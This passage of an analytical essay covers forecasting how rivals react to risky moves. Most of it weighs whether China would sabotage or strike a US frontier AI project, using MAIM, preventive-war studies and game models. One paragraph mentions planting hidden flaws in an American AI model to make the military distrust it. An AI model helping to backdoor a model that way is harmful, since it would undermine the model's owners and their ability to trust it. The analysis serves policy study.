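If the ministers accept the 35% and cancel the original plan, no one can score that forecast. Over time, such gaps can distort A's whole record.

Suppose 100 proposed deployments each have a true 20% chance of a clash. The analysts can't measure the risk exactly, so they forecast 10% for half of them and 30% for the other half. The ministers cancel every plan above 25%. The 50 plans forecast at 10% go ahead, and about 10 of them end in a clash. A reviewer will see that clashes happened twice as often as predicted and tell the analysts to be more pessimistic.

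But their average forecast for all 100 plans was 20%, which was exactly right. They were too pessimistic about the 50 cancelled plans, and nobody will find out. By the ministers' original values, all 100 plans were worth carrying out, because each raised the risk by only 15 percentage points, from the usual 5% to 20%. If the analysts follow the reviewer's advice, A will cancel even more good plans.

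The record can also make bad analysts look accurate. If a team calls every bold plan dangerous and those plans are dropped, only its forecasts about timid plans will be tested, and most of those will prove correct.

Simulations avoid the problem because researchers can carry out both options. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) save a strategy game partway through, change one thing in a copy, and play the copy to the end. In their trials, they gave a civilization a new form of government or 500 extra gold. They can then score forecasts for both the changed game and the original.

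One check suggests that forecasts about an intervention may be much harder than ordinary ones. A language model scored about 0.17 on ordinary questions, and about the same when the researchers added conditional wording but changed nothing in the game. Its score worsened to 0.36 when a civilization actually switched governments. Lee and colleagues call these trials demonstrations and warn that skill against rule-following programs may not carry over to opponents who adapt. A could use such games to find out which of its analysts handle "what if" questions badly, but not to calibrate a 35% forecast about B.

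### Partial remedies

A can score forecasts of early indicators, which it can observe whether or not the vessels sail. The analysts' figures implied a 26% chance that B would load live ammunition before the deployment. Had they recorded that forecast on 1 February, it would have received a Brier score of 0.55 when the photographs showed the loading, before the ministers made their decision. One bad score proves little, but if such signs keep appearing in more than 26% of cases, the analysts are probably underestimating how often they appear when no force follows, and the likelihood ratio of 3 is too high.

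When A cancels the plan, it can still score one forecast, the 5% chance of a clash while the vessels are in port, and it should record that forecast every time. Both remedies have a weakness, because an analyst may be good at predicting protests, preparations and quiet periods but poor at predicting when B will shoot.

A's analysts can also practise on moves that don't involve A. When another state sends a survey ship or a drone near B, or when B does something that a neighbour might resist, they can forecast the reaction without influencing the move. Fifteen such forecasts a year would produce 70 in less than five years. This sample will still lack the riskiest moves, because other governments also cancel plans that look too dangerous. B may also react very differently to a small neighbour's drone than to A's. The analysts should score their forecasts of B's reactions separately from their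 forecasts of other states' reactions, and check whether the people who do well on one also do well on the other.

A also needs dated records, because people remember their forecasts as better than they were. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that forecasters who have missed often say the event almost happened or will happen eventually. If B hasn't fired by day 90, an analyst who put the chance of firing at 80% can claim that a captain nearly did. A record made before the vessels sail should contain both probabilities, the cases behind the base rate, the likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, and what would change the analysts' minds. Somebody outside the team should review the records each year.

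The Canadian unit did something similar with little disruption, keeping the numbers in the internal versions of its reports and omitting them from the finished ones. A could do the same if its ministers insist on words, as long as the analysts choose the number before the word. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) recommend that American agencies fit forecasting methods more closely to the structured techniques their analysts use. The list of reasons in a dated record could come directly from those techniques.

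Records of cancelled plans are also worth keeping. A defector or an opened archive may later reveal what orders B's patrol boats had in March 2027. State A could then check whether its analysts had been right about the orders, though it still couldn't score the 35% forecast, because nobody would know whether the captains would have obeyed.

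## A hard case: would a rival attack a frontier AI project?

States have sent drones to places like the strait before, but no state is publicly known to have attacked another's AI project to stop it from pulling ahead. Analysts forecasting a rival's reaction to a frontier AI project therefore have no base rate to start from. The claimed stakes are also much higher. Some writers expect the first state with a superintelligence, an AI system that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field, to dominate all the others.

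An attack on such a project would be preventive, meant to stop a rival from gaining an advantage later rather than to head off an imminent attack. Most published arguments are about China attacking an American project, so the question below names those two countries, but the same logic applies to other pairs. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that Russia may have more reason to attack than China, because it has no other way to compete in AI.

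### Writing the question

> Suppose the US government announces on 1 March 2027 that it is merging the country's largest AI efforts into one project to build superintelligence first. What is the most serious action China will take by 28 February 2029 to delay AI development in the United States?

Forecasters should answer again for the case in which American companies go on competing with each other.

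| Outcome | What it covers |
|---|---|
| No attack | Spying, stealing software, sanctions and threats |
| Covert sabotage | Damage to software, equipment, power lines or people that China does not admit |
| Open cyberattack | Disruption through computer networks that China admits or does not try to hide |
| Physical strike | An open attack with missiles, drones or other weapons |

Covert sabotage is harder to recognise than a missile strike because it may look like bad luck. If a power transformer burns out or a training run keeps failing, the engineers may need months to find the cause, and they may never learn who was behind it. A panel with access to secret reports should therefore have an extra year to decide whether a rival was responsible, and be allowed to answer "unknown".

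The two forecasts may also differ less than Americans expect. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If China's leaders think the same way, they may fear a private project nearly as much as a government one.

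### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that rivals will sabotage any state's attempt to dominate through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival racing ahead would start with cyberattacks and might eventually bomb data centres or power stations. According to *Against racing to AGI*, the three present physical attacks as a last resort.

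They claim that states are already in this position and that governments should try to make it more stable. The second claim could be right even if the first is wrong. The first depends on whether the rival would notice the project, believe it is a threat, be able to stop it, and prefer an attack to its other options.

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides the argument slightly differently and gives a probability for each step:

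- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence: about 70%.
- If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months: about 60%.
- If it does, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war: about 60%.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%, which is his estimate that the whole argument is right. His estimate of the chance of an attack is higher, because the first two steps alone give 42%, and that excludes attacks that cause a shorter delay. In the 17% that makes up the difference, China attacks and the United States does not back down, which is probably the outcome both governments should fear most.

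Delaney gives no deadline, so nobody can check these forecasts against events. He also counts everything from a cyberattack to a nuclear explosion as an attack, though he thinks the extreme options are much less likely. Quoting the 42% as the chance that China will bomb a data centre would therefore greatly overstate the risk.

A test that counts only attacks could miss evidence for MAIM, because a successful threat makes an attack unnecessary. If Washington slowed its project out of fear, MAIM would have succeeded, but the question above would resolve as "no attack". Forecasters could separately predict whether the United States will delay a large training run by six months, but it would still be hard to tell why it did so. As Delaney notes, Washington might attribute the delay to its own safety concerns.

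### Noticing the project

Delaney expects China to follow American AI closely. He thinks American companies probably can't keep out Chinese spies, and that progress will take months or years, long enough for China to respond. But many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China could watch the right companies and still misjudge what it sees. A sudden improvement in algorithms could also surprise everyone.

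A rival has to decide when a project has become dangerous enough to attack, and AI development has no trigger as clear as a missile launch is in nuclear deterrence. The trigger usually suggested is AI starting to speed up its own development, but that happens gradually. A state could also add computing power in small steps without ever giving its rival an obvious reason to act. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) likewise warns that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) may be neither sudden nor observable.

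Delaney, whose sources include a reply to critics by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, answers that vague limits can still deter. Russia does not know exactly which actions by its aircraft would lead a NATO country to shoot one down, but it would probably take more risks if it knew that nobody would shoot. Delaney adds that a rival can make its limits clear by starting with small acts of sabotage and leaving time to negotiate.

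Both answers deal with how the United States learns what China will tolerate. They help less with how China learns what the United States is doing. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an American laboratory is secretly close to superintelligence, and that Chinese intelligence would raise an alarm in 80% of such cases but also in 20% of the others. When the alarm sounds, the chance that it is right is:

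(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 0.17

If China attacked at every alarm, about five attacks in six would be mistakes. Better spying would reduce false alarms, and so would an agreement that let each side check the other's data centres. Delaney thinks the stability of any MAIM arrangement depends on such verification.

The United States would have the same trouble with a Chinese project. CNAS recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and running an exercise on when and how Washington might intervene to stop China from developing it. RAND already runs similar exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series in which participants face a national crisis that is also a sign of where AI is heading, and someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion. An exercise on intervention could usefully include a false report of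 a breakthrough, to see how much proof officials ask for.

### Believing that it is a threat

China might see an American superintelligence coming and still not expect to be dominated by it. Delaney's main reason for doubt is nuclear weapons. Even a very capable AI would struggle to disable every Chinese missile, since China can keep its nuclear command systems off outside networks. Dozens of surviving warheads would be enough to devastate American cities. Patell and Guest say it is not at all clear that AI could give one country lasting control over the others. CNAS adds that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost, and might not always succeed.

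Patell and Guest don't think this settles the matter, because a rival may act on a danger that is not real. Chinese leaders' beliefs therefore matter more here than what American engineers can build, and the evidence about those beliefs is thin. CNAS looked at China's approach in four ways and concluded that it was "a messy and still-developing mix". AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing, but it does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and it may never do so.

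Official statements since the September talks are mostly about losing control of AI. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the new dialogue with China would cover testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences on AI. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. It also quotes a Chinese account in which Xi called for preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control.

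Neither account mentions a fear that the other country will use AI to rule the world. Perhaps neither leader has this fear, or perhaps a leader who has it would rather not admit it in public. A "superintelligence dialogue" also need not mean that Trump and his officials expect the kind of system Delaney describes, because according to Rediff they use "superintelligence" for artificial intelligence in general.

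China's reaction to the CNAS report is a little more informative. The report's lead author, Jacob Stokes, discusses ways to stop China if it is about to reach AGI first. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him as saying that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and that attacks with missiles and bombs would be the most dangerous option. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in a Chinese state newspaper, calls such talk "indistinguishable from terrorism" and stresses that both countries have nuclear weapons. An editorial is written partly for show, but if Chinese officials think that an attack on their data centres could start a war between nuclear powers, they probably expect Washington to see an attack on American ones the same way.

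### Being able to stop it

China could almost certainly disrupt an American project for a while. Delaney points out that computing power is concentrated in a few places, which makes it fairly easy to sabotage. China might also plant hidden flaws in an American model, or merely claim that it had, to make the US military distrust its own system. If attacks continued, the United States could move its computers underground or spread training over many sites, but that would take time and money and could let China catch up.

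Sabotage would probably not end the race, because algorithms and hardware would keep improving after an attack. For this reason, *Against racing to AGI* predicts that deterrence would slow AI progress but not halt it permanently. A rival that delays a project by six months may have to decide again a year later whether to attack, when the project is better defended.

Physical strikes are also difficult because the United States might not recognise a limited attack as limited. China's longest-range missiles carry nuclear warheads, so American officers watching one approach a data centre could not be sure what was on it during the half hour before it landed.

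### Preferring an attack to the alternatives

Instead of attacking, China could steal the software, copy American methods a few months later, or negotiate a slowdown on both sides. Delaney thinks China may count on catching up quickly, in which case it has no need to attack, although its shortage of advanced chips could keep it from catching up. A direct attack would also risk fierce retaliation, and bombing a civilian AI project would go far beyond what states currently do to each other.

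The theory of bargaining between states explains why a country might attack anyway. Patell and Guest cite the political scientist Robert Powell, who showed that a large shift in power can lead to war even if both sides know everything about each other. The weaker side would accept a fair deal today but can't trust the stronger side to keep it once the balance has changed.

Some invented values show how strong the fear would have to be. Suppose China's present position is worth 50 to it, a position under American domination 10, and a conventional war that stops the American project 20. Patell and Guest list three things that a rival might doubt, and China's leaders could put the chance that AI makes domination possible at 50%, the chance that the United States is on course to get there at 60%, and the chance that it would then use its power to crush China at 40%. The chance of domination is:

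0.50 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.12

Waiting is then worth 50 − 40 × 0.12 = 45.2, far more than the war. China would prefer war only if it put the chance of domination above 75%, and it might never prefer war if it expected the fighting to turn nuclear.

Covert sabotage looks better. If it halves the chance of domination and carries an expected loss of 2, including retaliation if the United States finds out, it is worth 50 − 40 × 0.06 − 2 = 45.6, slightly more than waiting. The same leaders could therefore reject a missile strike without much thought and approve a cyber operation.

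### Burdette and Demelash on preventive war

In their political study *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) reach a calmer conclusion than *Superintelligence Strategy*. They set out the variables that create pressure for preventive war, apply them to three scenarios, and judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to keep a rival from getting one.

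The variables are mostly leaders' beliefs. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, quoted in the AI newsletter *Import AI 430*, describes when an attack is most likely. Leaders would have to expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages. The danger rises further if they think that change will be fast and that whoever gets AGI first will stay ahead.

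*Import AI 430* argues that officials need to understand powerful AI to prepare for it, but that the better they understand it, the more reason they may have to consider an attack. For the same reason, someone who favours MAIM might want to make China more worried about American AI, which is one of the policies Delaney lists. An adviser who wanted to avoid an attack would have to be more careful about what to emphasise.

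The finding about monopolies implies that the state that is ahead is the more likely attacker, which is the reverse of the usual worry. One possible reason, from a LawAI commentary, is that the first country with AGI might be able to defeat any opponent and might attack before others caught up. A country that is behind would have to start a war against a stronger opponent based on a guess about what that opponent was building. American analysts who study only China's intentions could therefore miss the larger risk. They would also need to consider what Washington would do if it reached AGI first with China a year behind.

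The phrase "relatively more likely" doesn't show how large either risk is. The judgement would be correct if war to prevent a monopoly had a 0.5% chance and war to preserve one had 1%, or if the chances were 2% and 4%. A government would treat the second pair of risks very differently from the first. Patell and Guest place *Superintelligence Strategy* at the high end of published views on preventive conflict and Burdette's work at the low end.

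### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes, which states have carried out to stop a rival from gaining power later. Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor at Osirak in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

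Iran's experience fits MAIM fairly well, since covert sabotage came years before open bombing. But none of these targets belonged to a state with nuclear weapons, and governments usually held off when the owner could have retaliated with them. In 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, Soviet officials raised the idea of attacking its nuclear sites but did not go through with it. American officials had considered an attack before that test and also decided against it, so fear of nuclear retaliation was not the only restraint.

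From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Some Americans urged an attack on the Soviet Union before it could build its own, but the government never ordered one. This counts against the idea that a state with a monopoly will attack, but it is a single case, and the United States had too few bombs in those years to expect the quick victory that some people expect from AGI.

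As with the drones, an analyst has to count the feared programmes that nobody attacked, and should separate out those whose owners could retaliate with nuclear weapons. If ten cases remained and none had been bombed in peacetime, the true rate could still be as high as about 26%, calculated the same way as for the drones.

AI software is also easier to move than a reactor. A reactor takes years to build and stands in one place, but a company can copy its software to another data centre in hours. Even bombing a reactor did not always end a nuclear programme, since Iraq responded to the Osirak raid by putting more effort into a secret one. An attacker who expects a similar response from an AI project has less to gain from bombing it.

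Iran hit Amazon data centres with missiles in 2026, according to TechRadar. It was already at war with the United States and wasn't trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence, but the attack shows that a state at war may treat data centres as ordinary targets. That matters for the United States and China because they could go to war over Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Delaney thinks attacks on American AI sites would seem less outlandish once fighting had begun.

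### What the game models add

Several researchers have modelled the race as a game. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners each do better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. In RAND's version, the United States and China can each rush to develop AGI for fear of falling behind, or decide that the dangers of rushing outweigh the benefit of being first.

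Whether danger makes them slow down depends on what waiting achieves. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. In the nuclear case, a state gains from striking first only if the prize is worth more than:

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*

Here *π* is the chance that the strike disables the enemy's weapons, *D* is the damage from a nuclear war and *I* is a fixed loss from acting. With *π* at 50%, *D* at 1,000 and *I* at 10, the prize must be worth at least 1,020 to justify a strike. If *D* doubles, it must be worth 2,020. If *D* stays at 1,000 but the strike has only a 10% chance of working, it must be worth 9,100. A more damaging war and a more secure arsenal both make a strike harder to justify.

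*D* drops out of the model of the AGI race. A state that waits doesn't reduce the chance of a global catastrophe, because its rival goes ahead anyway. So the prospect of a catastrophe doesn't deter either side, however bad it would be.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result by letting dangers such as misuse and loss of control accumulate, which could create conditions for cooperation. If each project has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, two projects together have a 19% chance, so a state that drops out cuts the risk by 9 percentage points. If it values avoiding a catastrophe at 100 units, that reduction is worth 9 units, and it should drop out if being in the race is worth less than that. But if the risk is 10% however many states take part, dropping out doesn't reduce it.

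These games model whether to race, which is a separate choice from whether to attack a rival's project. The nuclear formula is the better guide to whether a state will attack, because bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centres does risk nuclear war. The models therefore suggest that a dangerous race is quite possible even if no state attacks another. But Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, which is the usual reason for racing, a race would also raise the risk of war between great powers.

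### Which premise matters most

The estimates conflict partly because they rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Estimate | Conclusion | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Rivals will sabotage any bid for dominance | Comparison with nuclear deterrence |
| Delaney | About 25% that attacks delay American AI and the United States backs down | One researcher's judgement of the published arguments |
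| Burdette and Demelash | Preventive war is unlikely | Political analysis of three scenarios |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Fear of catastrophe does not stop a race | A game with assumed payoffs |

None of these predictions comes from a forecaster with a record on similar questions. They also answer different questions, so Burdette and Demelash could be right that war is unlikely while Hendrycks and his colleagues are right that covert sabotage is likely. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) discusses a weakness in the comparison between MAIM and mutual assured destruction. Under mutual assured destruction, states threatened to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM requires them to strike first, at a project that has not yet hurt anyone. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from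 RAND's centre on AGI, calls MAIM a "hyperactive" version of the older doctrine, with a constant danger of pre-emption.

An analyst can find the most important premise by giving each one a low and a high estimate. Because the premises multiply, the one with the largest ratio between the two moves the answer most. These ranges are invented, but the published arguments leave room for all of them:

| Premise | Low | High | High divided by low |
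|---|---|---|---|
| China notices in time | 50% | 90% | 1.8 |
| It believes that the project threatens its survival | 20% | 80% | 4 |
| It can cause a serious delay | 45% | 90% | 2 |
| It prefers covert sabotage to the alternatives | 30% | 75% | 2.5 |
| It prefers a physical strike to the alternatives | 1% | 20% | 20 |

China's beliefs matter most in forecasting covert sabotage, while its preference for attacking matters far more than anything else in forecasting physical strikes. More research on whether China can see inside American laboratories would do little to narrow either forecast.

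Multiplying the low figures together, and then the high ones, gives a range of 1% to 49% for covert sabotage and 0.05% to 13% for a physical strike. Four reasonable-looking premises can therefore support very different conclusions, and an adviser who presents only one product hides that uncertainty.

The chain also leaves out a war that starts for another reason. With mid-range figures of 70%, 50%, 70% and 3%, the chance of a peacetime strike is about 0.7%. If there is a 5% chance of war over Taiwan in the same two years, and a 20% chance that China would then strike American data centres, that adds another percentage point. Someone forecasting physical strikes might therefore learn more from studying the risk of war over Taiwan than from studying AI.

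### Restraint and resilience

A government that wants to go ahead with a frontier project can try to make an attack less attractive. Patell and Guest propose restraint, by which they mean convincing rivals that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. In the earlier calculation, suppose this lowers China's estimate of the chance that America would crush it from 40% to 20%. The chance of domination then falls to 6%, and waiting is worth 47.6. Covert sabotage would halve the chance again but subtract 2 from China's payoff, leaving it worth 46.8, so China would do better to wait.

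Getting China to believe the promise is harder. Patell and Guest describe two obstacles. First, the promise has to hold after the balance of power has changed. An aggressive government could act peacefully for years, get superintelligence and then break its word, because the gain would be greater than any penalty. Voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign rival, and other countries might no longer be able to. Second, governments change. China might trust the current president and still fear the next one, or expect anyone with so much power to become more aggressive.

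They therefore look for steps that would make aggression difficult as well as harmful to the aggressor. One step is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI system's behaviour. Delaney similarly suggests requiring the system to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build a replacement without that rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such a limit. China would also need a way to check which rules the system actually followed, the same problem B has with the trackers' software.

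Patell and Guest admit that these measures would probably not be enough if China were certain that the United States was about to gain complete dominance and wanted to use it. They expect China to be less certain in practice, so a promise would only have to lower its fear somewhat, and such a promise is easier to make believable. The promise may not have to last forever if China expects to catch up.

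Hendrycks and Khoja argue the opposite, that states can't trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. If they are right, Beijing will still see a high chance that America would crush China, whatever Washington promises, and sabotage will remain worthwhile.

Resilience targets a different premise, that the rival can cause a serious delay. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry better able to withstand an attack. The idea comes from changes that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A rival gains less by attacking a project that would soon recover, and American progress continues. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues more broadly that resilience and risk management should be central to national AI strategy.

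This conflicts directly with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. Delaney's list of policies for people who favour MAIM includes building data centres in remote places, so that sabotage kills fewer people, and not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is going on. People who would rather see the United States race should instead harden the data centres in advance.

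Hardening could also frighten China. If it saw the United States moving its largest computers underground, it might conclude that the Americans were preparing to race and that sabotage would soon be impossible, which would give it a reason to attack before the work was finished. Suppose the new bunkers led China to raise its estimate of the chance of American domination from 12%, the figure used earlier, to 20%. Waiting would then be worth 42, and sabotage that still halved the risk would be worth 44, so the advantage of sabotage would grow from 0.4 to 2 during the months of construction. Frelinger and Mueller's plan is therefore safest if the United States can build up its defences gradually and explains them to China before construction starts.
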